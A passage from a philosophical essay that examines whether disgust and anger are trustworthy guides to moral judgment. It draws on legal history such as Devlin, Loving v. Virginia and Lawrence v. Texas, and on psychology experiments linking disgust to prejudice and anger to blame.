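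This would make disgust respond to something that matters morally. It would also apply to Ruth, who might well call the restaurant owner disgusting, though she might mean only that she is furious. Piazza (2017) cites research by Robin Nabi in which the word "disgust" mostly reminded people of offences like unfairness, cheating and lying, much as "anger" did, while "grossed out" reminded them of blood, vomit and dead bodies. If people use "disgust" as another word for anger, surveys in which they call cheating disgusting are weak evidence for Kumar's view.

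Plakias cites further evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, in which case neither gets any. In one study, players who received unfair offers made the facial expression typical of disgust. Fileva (2020), in *You Disgust Me. Or Do You?*, also argues that this is a distinct moral response, against sceptics who say that it is either not moral or not disgust. But even if people feel disgust at cheating, they also feel it at many things that involve no breach of trust. Kumar gives us a reason to take disgust seriously when someone has broken a trust, but we usually have to find out in some other way whether anyone has.

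### Disgust with a track record

Fischer thinks disgust can justify a moral belief without tracking any particular property of wrong acts. He treats it as a heuristic that people apply without noticing: if something is disgusting and members of our own community wouldn't do it, then it is wrong. The second condition explains why cleaning toilets can be disgusting without seeming wrong, since people we count as members of our community do it every day.

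The rule is only as reliable as the community's norms. Fischer thinks people can reasonably assume there are good reasons for those norms until they discover otherwise, because others may have thought about them more carefully. He imagines a man, Steve, who is disgusted by gay sex and concludes that it is wrong. Steve then discovers that neither he nor anyone in his community has a good argument for this, and he stops condemning it. The same happens with several other sexual practices. When he hears of a new one that disgusts him, he should no longer treat his disgust as evidence that it is wrong, because his disgust has been wrong about sex too often.

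Steve is also disgusted by dog fighting and factory farming, and he easily finds independent reasons to condemn both. Fischer thinks that when Steve later feels disgusted by slaughter on a well-run family farm, he may trust the feeling for a while, even without a reason. But if he keeps looking for a reason and never finds one, he should eventually stop trusting the feeling.

Keeping a separate record for each subject is a good idea, and it could help Tom, whose disgust has presumably misled him about same-sex couples before. But it may make Steve too confident about the farm. In the cases he got right, he could see that animals were suffering, and this may have been what disgusted him. His record would then be evidence that his disgust is reliable when suffering is visible, but not much evidence about a case where there is hardly any suffering and he is perhaps reacting to the blood. A fair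 record would need some cases where he was disgusted before he knew whether anything was wrong.

### When the judgment comes first

May objects to using disgust as evidence. If someone is disgusted by cloning because she already believes it is wrong, her disgust shows that she has the belief, but not that the belief is true. Kass's argument therefore requires disgust to be a substantial cause of people's moral judgments, and May denies that it is. He compares the slight effect of disgust to a performance error, a mistake that doesn't reflect what a person understands. For example, people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that Noah was the one who took them.

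May contrasts disgust with people's beliefs about an agent's intentions. In a study by Fiery Cushman, Jenny is welding with a partner and may or may not intend to burn the partner's hand. Changing what Jenny believed and wanted moved the average wrongness rating from one end of the scale almost to the other. May takes this as a sign that people's beliefs about intentions are part of the normal process of moral judgment, whereas disgust interferes with it from outside.

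This conclusion rests mostly on experiments with incidental disgust. May's point about the order of events doesn't depend on them, and it seems right that a feeling can't add support to the judgment that produced it. Still, people don't always know what they have judged. A nurse may feel disgusted by the way a colleague jokes with a confused patient before she realises that he is humiliating the patient to amuse the other staff. If she had already noticed the humiliation without putting it into words, her disgust results from that and isn't a second reason to condemn him, but it is still how she finds out that she has noticed something. May himself allows that disgust can draw attention to facts that matter, as when an employee spits in his boss's coffee and an onlooker's disgust makes her think about the risk of illness. He thinks her moral judgment then rests on the risk.

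### What disgust adds to three cases

We can test these views by counting the harm, deceit and disrespect in a case and asking what disgust adds. But disgust may affect the count. A post on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, argues that disgust shapes what people perceive as harmful. So it helps to ask whether someone would worry as much about the same harm from an act that didn't disgust her.

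Kass's first objection to human cloning is that any attempt would be an unethical experiment on the child. The scientists who made Dolly transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one lamb. This is a strong reason not to try the same thing with people, but it would no longer apply if the procedure became safe. Kass also worries that a cloned child would grow up being compared with the person she was copied from, particularly if her parents wanted her to replace a child who died. Disgust may have led some people to this worry, but the worry is about how parents would treat the child, and they might treat her well.

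Suppose cloning is safe and the parents love the child for her own sake. Kass would still object that they had manufactured her instead of begetting her. People can consider that objection without being disgusted, and if it isn't a good one, their disgust gives us little reason to accept it, because they might feel the same about any strange new way of having children. Kass denies that strangeness is what repels us, but he can't establish this from the feeling alone. May reports that his survey data challenge the assumption that most people find cloning repugnant, and suggests that opposition may come mainly from fear or thoughts about harm and fairness.

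Plakias thinks disgust at cloning can be fitting while the law on it is unclear and attitudes towards it are spreading. By her standard, the disgust would become less fitting once a government banned cloning and enforced the ban. That makes sense if disgust is a way to discourage imitation, but the ban would not make cloning any less wrong. Disgust may matter more for describing a person's values than for judging whether cloning is wrong. A woman who is still repelled by safe cloning may care deeply that children come as a surprise rather than being designed, and an account of her values should include this even if cloning is permissible.

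Suppose an official takes bribes to move families up the waiting list for public housing. Families who can't pay wait longer, he lies about how he chose, and he treats people with an equal claim as if they didn't matter. This is already enough to condemn him. As Kumar suggests, someone disgusted by him may also think about what happens when other officials start taking bribes and applicants assume they have to pay. This harm is serious and easy to miss if we look at one bribe at a time. But once we have counted it, our disgust gives us no further reason to think he did wrong.

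Disgust may still be useful in this case. An honest clerk who finds bribery revolting is less likely to accept a small gift from an applicant, and her colleagues may behave better because they know she would be disgusted if they took one. These are good reasons to want clerks to feel disgust, but they don't make it additional evidence against the official.

**Harmless consensual incest.** An adult brother and sister, neither of whom has any power over the other, freely choose to have sex. She can't become pregnant, nobody else finds out, and neither is hurt by it or regrets it. Most people will probably be disgusted, and many will say it is wrong. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues interviewed people about "harmless taboo violations" like eating a dog that was already dead. Those who condemned the acts often looked for a harm and, when reminded that there wasn't one, still said the acts were wrong.

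In the siblings' case, disgust would have to provide all the evidence of wrongdoing, since there is no harm, deceit or disrespect, and it is not well suited to this. Sex between close relatives often involves coercion, damage to a family or a risk to children, so a strong general aversion to it is useful. But the aversion doesn't go away when we learn that a particular case has none of these features, just as people still don't want the juice after they learn that the cockroach was sterile. Fischer's rule would let someone presume at first that the siblings did wrong, but the presumption should weaken if nobody can find a reason. A researcher writing for the Cultural Cognition Project also notes that people can be disgusted by incest without thinking it is morally wrong.

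Some people may condemn the siblings because they don't believe the story. In real life that doubt would be sensible, because a brother who says his sister wasn't hurt could easily be wrong, and disgust might be a good reason to ask her. Keeping a law against incest might also be wise, since courts would struggle to tell harmless cases from abusive ones. But both of these concerns are about harm we can't see, so they give us no reason to condemn two people who we know have harmed nobody.

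## Disgust's record of supporting prejudice

Nussbaum thinks disgust at a whole group does far more damage than disgust at a single act like the siblings', because societies have often used disgust at groups to justify excluding or punishing people who had done nothing wrong. She makes this argument in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) and *From Disgust to Humanity* (2010).

### From bodies to groups

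Nussbaum begins with disgust at what she calls primary objects, such as faeces, blood and corpses. As Bellevue College's *The Emotional Roots of Prejudice and Bigotry* (2017) explains, she accepts that this disgust is often sensible. But she thinks these objects also trouble us because they remind us that we are animals and will decay. Since we can't stop being animals, we look for a group, usually one with little power, that can seem more animal than we are. We imagine its members as smelly, slimy or excessively sexual, although they are no more so than anyone else. This is projective disgust, which Nussbaum says gives people a "buffer zone" between themselves and their own animality. In an interview with Sanchez in *Soundbite*, she traces anti-Semitism, misogyny, the traditional Hindu caste hierarchy and discrimination against gay people to such projections.

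Nussbaum thinks law should not rest on disgust, with a small exception for nuisances such as the stench of a neighbour's sewage. A lawmaker who wants to ban theft can explain to anyone what the victim loses, but one who wants to ban gay sex because it disgusts him can give no reason to someone who doesn't share the feeling. In Reason's *Discussing Disgust*, she accepts that laws may respond to anger or fear that stands up to scrutiny, but she says disgust involves an irrational wish not to be an animal. According to The American Prospect's *From Disgust to Humanity* (2010), the law would lose little by ignoring disgust, because we have other good reasons to ban the acts of violence that disgust us.

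The explanation based on animality is open to doubt. Metapsychology's *Hiding from Humanity* suggests that disgust may instead be a way of acknowledging our humanity. A father changing a nappy can be disgusted without pretending that his own body is any different. But Nussbaum's case against disgust in law would be nearly as strong if people treated groups as contaminating for some other reason.

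### Disgust in courts and customs

In 1957, a British government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private sex between consenting men. Patrick Devlin, a High Court judge, attacked its reasoning in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may protect that morality by law, much as it punishes treason. He would consult the sort of ordinary person who sits on a jury to find out what that morality is. He thought it would be wrong to keep the law simply out of disgust, but that nobody could ignore disgust "if it is deeply felt and not manufactured". Such disgust, he said, is a good sign that people are near the limit of what they will tolerate.

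Devlin already required something like calm review, because he did not want lawmakers to act on a passing revulsion. He asked whether people thought homosexuality an abominable vice when they looked at it "calmly and dispassionately". Tom's verdict at breakfast would have met this requirement.

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replied to Devlin in *Immorality and Treason* (1959) that lawmakers should also ask whether the public's feeling rests on ignorance, superstition or misunderstanding, and whether people realise how much misery and blackmail the punishment causes. In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), he objected that Devlin had no evidence that private sexual behaviour endangers society, and compared the claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Hart's questions are useful because we can ask them without assuming that disgust is always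 mistaken, and we could ask them about beliefs that people hold without any feeling.

Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967, but the American courts took longer. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who considered sodomy an offence of "deeper malignity" than rape. The Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), when 13 states still had such laws. The majority held that a state may not make private consensual sex a crime merely because most people have traditionally thought it immoral. This goes further than Nussbaum's argument, since it rules out moral disapproval as a sufficient reason for such laws whether or not anyone is disgusted.

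The bans on interracial marriage were more closely connected with contamination. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatsoever" of other ancestry, though it allowed a small amount of Native American ancestry. People treat juice that has touched a cockroach in much the same way, as if any trace spoils it. In 1955, Virginia's highest court defended the ban as a way to prevent "the corruption of blood". Three years later, a Gallup poll found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people, so the ban would probably have passed Devlin's test. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

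Disgust was only one of the motives behind these bans. The judge who convicted Richard and Mildred Loving justified the ban by saying that God had put the races on separate continents. Virginia banned only interracial marriages that involved a white person, which the Supreme Court took as evidence that the purpose was to maintain white supremacy. Many white families who would not share a drinking fountain with Black people ate meals prepared by Black cooks. If they had mainly feared contamination, the food should have worried them more. Their disgust seems to have depended on whether someone was claiming to be their equal.

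High-caste Hindus in India long treated the people now usually called Dalits as polluting, barred them from wells and temples, and left them to remove human waste and dead animals. In 1927, the Dalit lawyer B. R. Ambedkar, who later led the drafting of India's constitution, took a crowd to drink from a public water tank in the town of Mahad. Local high-caste Hindus then purified the water by pouring in a mixture that included cow dung and urine. Rules about purity and rank can explain this response, but fear of infection can't. The constitution abolished untouchability in 1950. Disgust at outsiders still takes similar forms elsewhere. The American feminist magazine Ms. describes protesters in Arizona spraying undocumented immigrants with the disinfectant Lysol.

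### Do easily disgusted people dislike gay people more?

These cases show that people expressed disgust at the groups they mistreated, but not how much the disgust contributed to the mistreatment. Psychologists have studied this by comparing people who are more and less easily disgusted, and by causing disgust to see whether attitudes change.

*Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Intuitive Disapproval of Gays* (Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) measured disapproval indirectly, drawing on earlier research which found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they think it is wrong. In the first study, 22 students read about a director whose music video would, as a side effect, encourage gay men to French-kiss in public. Another 22 read the same story about "couples". On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the encouragement as more intentional in the story about gay men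 (4.36 against 2.91). Among those who read that story, the more easily disgusted gave much higher ratings, a pattern that did not appear in the other group. Asked directly, most students saw nothing wrong with gay men kissing in public, and their answers were unrelated to how easily they felt disgust. A second study timed how quickly 82 students paired gay and straight couples with pleasant or unpleasant words, and found that the more easily disgusted had more negative associations with gay people.

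FORRT's *Disgust sensitivity predicts intuitive disapproval of gays* lists one replication of the first result, part of the Many Labs 2 project (2018), and records it as a failure. Among 7,117 people, the average ratings were 3.48 for gay kissing and 3.51 for kissing in general. The correlation between disgust and the ratings (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) was .12 in the story about gay men and .07 in the other story. Easily disgusted people may therefore just be slightly stricter about public behaviour.

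A much larger survey did find a direct link, but a weak one. *Disgust sensitivity relates to attitudes toward gay men and lesbian women* (van Leeuwen, Inbar and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 11,200 heterosexual adults in 31 countries, who rated how disgusting they found things like accidentally touching someone's bloody cut, and how warmly they felt towards various groups. The correlations between disgust and dislike of gay men and lesbians ranged from .07 to .11. A correlation of .10 means that differences in disgust account for about 1% of the differences in dislike. Easily disgusted people also tended to dislike prostitutes, promiscuous people and atheists. When the researchers controlled for dislike of other groups, about 92% of the relation with dislike of gay men disappeared. Disgust at infection may therefore have less to do with gay men in particular than with people who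 break traditional rules, especially about sex.

This counts somewhat against Nussbaum's psychological theory. If people project disgust onto groups because their own bodies trouble them, we might expect the most squeamish people to be much more prejudiced than others. But the finding doesn't show that projective disgust is rare. A questionnaire about bloody cuts measures general squeamishness, and a man can be relaxed about blood but disgusted by gay couples because of what he learned as a child, as may be true of Tom.

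### Does disgust cause the prejudice?

In *Disgusting Smells Cause Decreased Liking of Gay Men* (2011), Inbar, Pizarro and Bloom tested whether disgust causes prejudice by spraying a bin with a novelty stink spray before some students entered the room. All the students then rated their feelings towards 19 groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those in the smelly room rated gay men about 13 points lower than heterosexual men, while the others rated the two groups about equally. The smell affected liberals as much as conservatives.

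That is a big difference for a bad smell, but it came from only 59 students, most of them women, and was only just statistically significant. The smell had no effect on feelings towards African Americans or old people, on opinions about gay marriage, or on a timed word-pairing test like the one in the 2009 study. The same team repeated the experiment and again found less warmth towards gay men. In *Induced Disgust Affects Implicit and Explicit Responses Toward Gay men and Lesbians*, Cunningham, Forestell and Dickter used vials instead of a spray, and people who smelled "body odor" were colder towards gay men than people whose vial had no smell. Neither experiment had a large sample, and the effect of a bitter drink on moral judgment vanished in a larger study, so we should be cautious about these results too.

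*Fanning the flames of prejudice* (Dasgupta, DeSteno and colleagues, 2009) reports three experiments on whether different negative emotions affect prejudice differently. When people knew nothing about a group, both disgust and anger produced a bias against it. With familiar groups, of the two emotions, only disgust increased bias against gay people and only anger increased bias against Arabs. An emotion seems to strengthen a prejudice only if it matches what people already believe about the group. If so, disgust did not create the prejudice against gay people in these experiments, because participants already held the stereotype.

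Dasgupta's team found an effect on the timed tests. Inbar's team found no effect on those tests but did find one on the direct ratings. Inbar and colleagues suggest that people notice disgusting pictures and correct for them when stating their opinions, but don't correct for a subtle smell. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Prejudice can also influence disgust. According to *Emotion and Prejudice*, just thinking about a group can produce an emotion that people then transfer to something unrelated. A belief that gay men are harmful could also produce both the disgust and the disapproval. In *harm mediates the disgust immorality link*, Ritter and Gray report three studies in which perceived harm accounted for much of the connection between disgust and moral condemnation, including condemnation of gay marriage. *On disgust and moral judgment* separates three claims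 about disgust and morality, and concludes that the least supported is that disgust makes people see something as immoral in the first place.

So the experiments don't establish that disgust is a major cause of prejudice against groups. With caste, prejudice plausibly caused much of the disgust. A community that makes one group carry away its waste will come to associate that group with waste, and its members may then think their disgust has a basis. The exclusion would then have produced the disgust that seems to justify it, and that disgust would be no better as evidence than the contempt that led to it.

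### What the record shows about disgust

People remember the cases of caste, sodomy and interracial marriage because all three had bad outcomes. Suppose disgust contributed to 1,000 condemnations in some country, and 100 of them were unjust. A historian who studied only the laws later repealed could find that disgust had been wrong every time, even though it had been right in the other 900 cases. The disgust that supports the taboo on mutilating corpses gets little study because hardly anyone wants to abolish that taboo.

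Religious doctrine and once-respectable theories about race supported many of the same laws as disgust did, so a fair record would include them too. In *A Lot to Ask*, Case (2010) says Nussbaum traces all opposition to gay people's legal rights to the politics of disgust, but Case thinks this explains too little. The record counts against disgust in particular only if disgust goes wrong more often than these other grounds for judgment, or in a way that is harder to correct.

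Disgust at a kind of person is evidence of wrongdoing only if people are more likely to feel it towards groups whose members do wrong than towards groups whose members don't. Dalits, Jews and gay men had little in common except low standing or customs that the majority disliked. It is hard to think of a case where disgust at people because of their birth, their work or whom they love revealed a wrong that others had missed. Disgust at torturers is different, because we call someone a torturer for what he has done.

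Selection is less of a problem for this narrower argument. A defender of disgust could answer the argument with examples of the missing successes, as Kass tried to do for disgust at acts, but the obvious examples all involve groups that we identify by their conduct. We also can't use the narrower argument to decide whether to trust disgust at a bribe.

Campaigners have used disgust against cruelty as well. In 1791, the pamphleteer William Fox urged British families to give up sugar from the West Indies, arguing that anyone who ate a pound of it was in effect eating two ounces of human flesh. He wanted sugar to disgust readers as cannibalism would, and many people stopped buying it. The disgust made distant slavery harder to ignore, though Fox had other reasons for thinking it wrong.

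Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to expose the treatment of workers in Chicago's meat industry, but his readers were mostly revolted by what might be in their sausages. They noticed the danger to themselves much more readily than the wrong done to the workers. Congress passed a meat inspection law that year but did little for the workers.

If the record mainly discredits disgust at kinds of people, Tom may say that it doesn't apply to him, since he is disgusted by a kiss. But if he would have smiled at a man and a woman kissing in the same way, his disgust depends on who was kissing. Texas made the same distinction when it banned acts between two men that it allowed between a man and a woman. The state said that it was punishing conduct, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor answered in *Lawrence* that the conduct was closely correlated with being homosexual.

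Tom could correctly reply that changing the people sometimes changes the act. A kiss that is fine between two adults may be abuse between an adult and a child. We can explain that difference by what a child understands and can consent to. But if all Tom can say is that two men kissing is disgusting, he is relying on the kind of disgust with the worst record of supporting prejudice.

Even disgust that begins with a wrongful act can spread to its victims. In 1792, another opponent of slavery, Andrew Burn, told readers to avoid West Indian sugar because it contained the sweat and other bodily filth of the enslaved people who made it. The disgust his pamphlet aroused may have persuaded some families to stop buying sugar, but it also encouraged them to recoil from the bodies of the people he wanted to free.

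## What anger reveals and what it distorts

Aristotle defined anger as a painful desire for revenge after an apparent slight. Many later accounts drop the revenge but still hold that an angry person sees a wrong, holds someone responsible for it, and usually wants something done about it. Ruth thinks that the dishwasher has been cheated, that the restaurant owner cheated him, and that the owner should pay. She could be right about only some of this. If the owner sent the money and a payroll company kept it, she has noticed a real wrong but blamed the wrong person. Or she may blame the right person but demand far too much, such as that the owner never run a restaurant again.

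Tom's disgust involves fewer claims than anger does. He wants to get away from the kiss, but he needn't think that it hurt anyone or that the men owe anybody anything. Anger has an advantage because we can check claims about injury and responsibility, but this only helps if people become less angry when the claims turn out to be false.

### How anger and disgust differ

Russell and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Moral Anger, But Not Moral Disgust, Responds to Intentionality*, gave 241 people, mostly young women, one of eight versions of a story about a scientist who grows a steak from cells and cooks it. The cells come from a sheep or from the scientist's own arm. She eats the steak or serves it to a guest as beef, and she either knows what it is or doesn't know because an assistant mislabelled the cells. People were angrier when she knew what the meat was, and when she served it to a guest. They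 were more disgusted when the meat was human.

They were also more disgusted when she knew. But people who are angry about something often say they are disgusted too, so the researchers adjusted each emotion for the other. After this adjustment, the scientist's knowledge still increased anger but made no difference to disgust. This is good evidence that anger responds to intention, but weaker evidence that disgust doesn't, because the adjustment may have removed some real disgust along with the anger.

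In later experiments, disgust did depend on what people wanted. In *Beyond Purity* (Giner-Sorolla and Chapman, 2016), 139 students read stories in which someone did or didn't want to hurt another person, and did or didn't hurt them. After a similar adjustment, a desire to cause harm increased disgust but had no overall effect on anger, while actual harm increased anger but not disgust. So the claim that disgust doesn't depend on intention is most plausible for taboos about the body, as in Tom's case. If Tom learned that the two men were actors rehearsing a scene, he would probably still want to look away.

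Anger also seems to change more readily than disgust. In *Moral anger is more flexible than moral disgust* (2011), Russell and Giner-Sorolla asked people to judge an offence, such as kicking or eating a dog, then list circumstances that might change their opinion and judge the offence again in light of them. Their disgust stayed the same but their anger changed, and only the changes in anger predicted changes in moral judgment. The participants only imagined the new circumstances, so learning about real ones might affect them differently.

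Apologies can also reduce anger. In a Japanese experiment by Ohbuchi, Kameda and Agarie (1989), students did badly on a task because of an assistant's mistakes. They felt better and judged the assistant less harshly if the assistant apologised. An apology from the two men would probably not reduce Tom's disgust, because they would still have kissed.

Clark and Fessler (2014), in *The role of disgust in norms*, think such comparisons underestimate disgust. People may like a smell when told it comes from Parmesan but dislike the same smell if they think it comes from dirty socks. Anger can also be stubborn. Clark and Fessler cite an experiment in which people who had seen a criminal escape justice punished unrelated offenders more harshly. Russell and Giner-Sorolla, in *Bodily-Moral Disgust*, cite the same experiment as evidence in favour of anger, because the effect disappeared when people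 heard that justice had been done. The two readings are compatible, since anger often fades once the wrong is addressed but may last for years if it isn't. If the dishwasher is still unpaid and furious next year, that doesn't suggest his anger is unreasonable.

Psychologists also often say that anger is about acts and disgust is about persons. Disgust does seem to be connected with bad character, but the evidence that anger is mainly about acts is mixed. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman tested the distinction by asking people to compare a man who beats his unfaithful girlfriend with a man who beats his girlfriend's cat. People thought that beating the woman was the worse act but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person, and they leaned towards anger at the first man and disgust at the second. In another experiment, 71% of people chose a disgusted face over an angry one for someone who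 wanted to do harm and failed, compared with 45% for someone who did harm without wanting to. This difference was clear only when the researchers asked about the person. When they asked about the act, actual harm did not produce more anger than a failed attempt, though the theory predicted that it would.

Judging the person isn't always a fault. Clark and Fessler point out that we stop accepting apologies from someone who keeps repeating the offence. If the owner apologises every time he withholds wages, Ruth would be sensible to conclude that he is dishonest and ignore the next apology.

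Angry people are also more likely to give reasons that others can assess. For *Social Justifications for Moral Emotions* (2011), Russell and Giner-Sorolla asked people to explain their feelings about paedophiles. People tended to explain their anger by mentioning things like the abuse of power, but often explained their disgust by just saying that paedophiles were gross. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied a list of possible reasons, so people can justify disgust but don't usually think they need to.

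### Anger before the words for it

Ruth can say exactly why she is angry, but some people can't. In *Anger and the Politics of Naming* (1980), the philosopher Naomi Scheman imagines a woman called Alice who joins a women's discussion group. Alice believes she has no reason to complain about her life at home, so she blames herself for her low moods and occasional outbursts. As she talks to the other women, she comes to see that she is angry and has good reason to be. Scheman thinks Alice can recognise her moods as anger partly because she now sees her situation differently, and doesn't think the anger was there fully formed all along. Rechnitzer and Schmidt cite this example in their argument against the calmness condition.

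In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said she had left for personal reasons, and the authorities rejected her claim. The women who met to help her found that they had all had similar experiences, and they chose the name "sexual harassment" for them. If someone had asked Wood for her considered moral judgments before that meeting, she might have reported only that she had been miserable at work.

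A group can also talk its members into a grievance. Alice's new friends might persuade her that her husband is exploiting her when she is only short of sleep. Her anger is better supported if it leads her to notice facts she can check, such as who gets up with the baby and whose career they moved for.

Alison Jaggar generalises the idea in *Love and Knowledge* (1989), using the term "outlaw emotions" for feelings that conflict with what a society expects people to feel. An example is the anger of people mocked by a racist joke while everyone else laughs. Jaggar thinks people in subordinate positions have such feelings more often because the existing arrangements harm them more. Their anger or unease may be the first sign that something is unjust. But a person who has never met anyone else with the same feeling may well conclude that something is wrong with her.

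Bigots can have outlaw emotions too. A man who is furious that his daughter's school has a Black head teacher may find that nobody around him shares the feeling. Jaggar answers that emotions are appropriate if they would be characteristic of a society in which everyone thrives, or would help to create one. This excludes the man's fury, but using the test requires knowing a lot about what makes people thrive. An outlaw emotion is a good reason to investigate a social arrangement, but it doesn't establish that the arrangement is unjust. It may be a better reason to investigate when many people at the bottom share it.

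### Apt anger that does no good

In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger may be apt even if, as angry people are often told, it will only make things worse. Anger is apt, roughly, when it responds to a real moral violation, for the right reason and in proportion. She compares feeling apt anger to appreciating art. Someone who has only read that a painting is beautiful lacks something that a person moved by it has, and someone who knows about an injustice but feels nothing may similarly fail to appreciate how bad it is.

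Oppressed people may therefore have to choose between the anger their situation merits and the behaviour most likely to improve it. Srinivasan calls this an affective injustice, an additional wrong to people who have already suffered one. The dishwasher might stay polite because he is more likely to get his wages that way. An interviewer who inferred from his politeness that he didn't much mind would misunderstand what he values. Srinivasan's argument removes one bad reason for dismissing apt anger, but it doesn't give the interviewer a way to recognise it.

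In *The Case for Rage* (2021), Myisha Cherry defends what she calls Lordean rage, after the poet Audre Lorde. This is anger at racism that motivates people to end it, and it includes concern for others' freedom as well as their own. Cherry contrasts it with several other kinds, including "wipe rage", in which people blame another race for their troubles and want to get rid of that race. We can distinguish the two by asking whom the anger targets, what the angry person wants to do, and who would benefit.

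Someone can be shouting and still give good answers to these questions. But the answers depend on facts as well as aims. White nationalists also say they are fighting an injustice, and to reject that claim we have to look at who is actually doing what to whom. Cherry's defence applies to people who are angry about real racism, but it doesn't show that rage is generally a reliable sign of it.

### Who passes a test of calm?

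Suppose 100 people work in the restaurants of Ruth's town. Employers have withheld wages from 20 of them, and 18 of those 20 are too angry about it to meet Rawls's calmness condition. Of the other 80, 5 are too upset for unrelated reasons. If we ask only the calm workers whether withholding wages is a serious wrong, we will hear from 2 people who have experienced it and 75 who haven't. People who have experienced it are 20% of the workers but less than 3% of those we consult.

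The condition is the same for everyone, but it excludes many more victims than bystanders because people are usually angrier about wrongs done to them. We could wait for the 18 to calm down. Some will when they get their money, but others may have decided that complaining is useless, and by then they may describe late wages as just part of the job.

Someone also has to decide who is calm. Halberstadt and colleagues (2020) showed pictures of children's faces to 178 prospective American teachers, who mistook Black children's expressions for anger more often than white children's. If interviewers have the same bias, they will exclude some Black people who aren't angry. Interviewers could instead ask people whether they are angry, but Alice would have said she was not.

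### The wish for payback

Nussbaum, who had defended anger as a better basis for law than disgust, became much more critical of it in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She argues that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer in return, and that this wish rarely makes sense. If Ruth wants the owner to suffer because she thinks it would make up for what he did, Nussbaum calls this magical thinking, since his bankruptcy would not get the dishwasher any money. If Ruth instead wants him humiliated because he treated another man as beneath him, his humiliation would change their relative standing, but Nussbaum thinks this wish gives status far too much importance.

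In her view, a reasonable person will soon turn from payback to doing some good, such as recovering the wages and making it harder for employers to do this again. She allows that anger can be a useful signal that something is wrong, motivate people to act, and deter wrongdoers. She also approves of an unusual kind of anger that she calls Transition-Anger, in which someone thinks only that an act is outrageous and that something should be done about it.

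This kind of anger may not be so unusual. Srinivasan thinks an angry person may want the wrongdoer to recognise what he has done rather than to suffer for it, and plenty of people calm down after a sincere apology. But even if Nussbaum is right about what most angry people want, Ruth can give up the wish for payback and keep her belief that the owner did wrong. Nussbaum's argument gives us good reason to distrust angry demands, but much less reason to think that angry people are mistaken about whether anyone has wronged them.

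### Anger's effect on judgment

Glen Pettigrove's *Meekness and "Moral" Anger* (2012) draws on psychological research to argue that anger also distorts what people believe, making them quick to blame others, too sure of themselves and more reliant on stereotypes. In an experiment by Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer (1994), angry students were more likely than those in a neutral mood to think a fellow student guilty of misconduct when the accusation fitted a stereotype about him. Sad students did not show this bias. Since anger also makes people confident, they may be slow to suspect that it is affecting their judgment.

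Much of this research concerns anger carried over from something unrelated. Ruth's anger comes from the case itself, so it at least has a relevant cause. But if anger makes people think less carefully, its cause may not matter much. Ruth could be right to be angry about the wages, and her anger could still keep her from asking whether the owner has a good explanation. If the owner belongs to a group with a reputation for dishonesty, she should be especially careful.

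Pettigrove also denies that we need anger to recognise wrongs. *Anger and Moral Judgment* (2014), which he wrote with Koji Tanaka, discusses the patient person admired in Christian, Jewish and Buddhist traditions, who can judge that an act is wrong without being angry. This is a strong objection to the view that moral judgment requires anger, but it is less of a problem for Scheman. A patient monk has usually spent years learning what counts as a wrong, whereas Alice's community taught her that her situation was fine. If she had been more patient, she might never have questioned it.

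### Whether he did wrong and what he deserves

Ruth may say both that the owner did wrong and that he deserves to lose his restaurant. Most criticisms of anger weaken the second judgment more than the first. Nussbaum's argument is about payback, and the experiments on carried-over anger mostly found that it affected blame and punishment, not judgments about whether anyone had done wrong.

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), a study of punitive damages, suggests that people who share an angry reaction may still have little idea what penalty it justifies. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked 899 Texans eligible for jury service to consider cases in which a company had injured someone. Those who rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, or how severely it should be punished, on a scale from 0 to 6 largely agreed about which cases were worse. Those who had to set the damages in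 dollars gave very different amounts. This suggests that we can learn more from angry people by asking which of two wrongs is worse than by asking what the penalty should be, although agreement doesn't prove that they ranked the cases correctly.

Luck may also distort the penalty. Suppose two owners withhold the same wages for the same reason, but the first owner's worker has savings and the second owner's worker is evicted. Since anger tends to increase with the harm done, Ruth will probably be angrier with the second owner. He may owe more compensation because he caused a bigger loss, but it is much less obvious that he deserves a harsher punishment, since both owners did the same thing.

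So anyone inferring Ruth's values from her outburst should treat "he cheated him" and "he should lose everything" as two judgments. She may withdraw the second after a night's sleep without changing her mind about the first. She may also really believe in harsh punishment, but to tell, we would need to know whether she favours it in cases that don't make her furious.

### Anger on social media

Much of the anger that researchers can easily collect is on social media, where other users reward it. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady and colleagues (2021) trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets. These came from 7,331 people who had posted about either Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court or the removal of a passenger from a United Airlines flight. People who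 received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later.

Those data alone can't show that the likes caused the change, because an outrageous event could produce both more likes and more outrage. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which a total of 240 people chose what to post on a simulated network. When outraged posts earned more likes, participants learned to choose them more often. On Twitter, members of politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, but likes and shares influenced them less, perhaps because they already knew what their networks expected.

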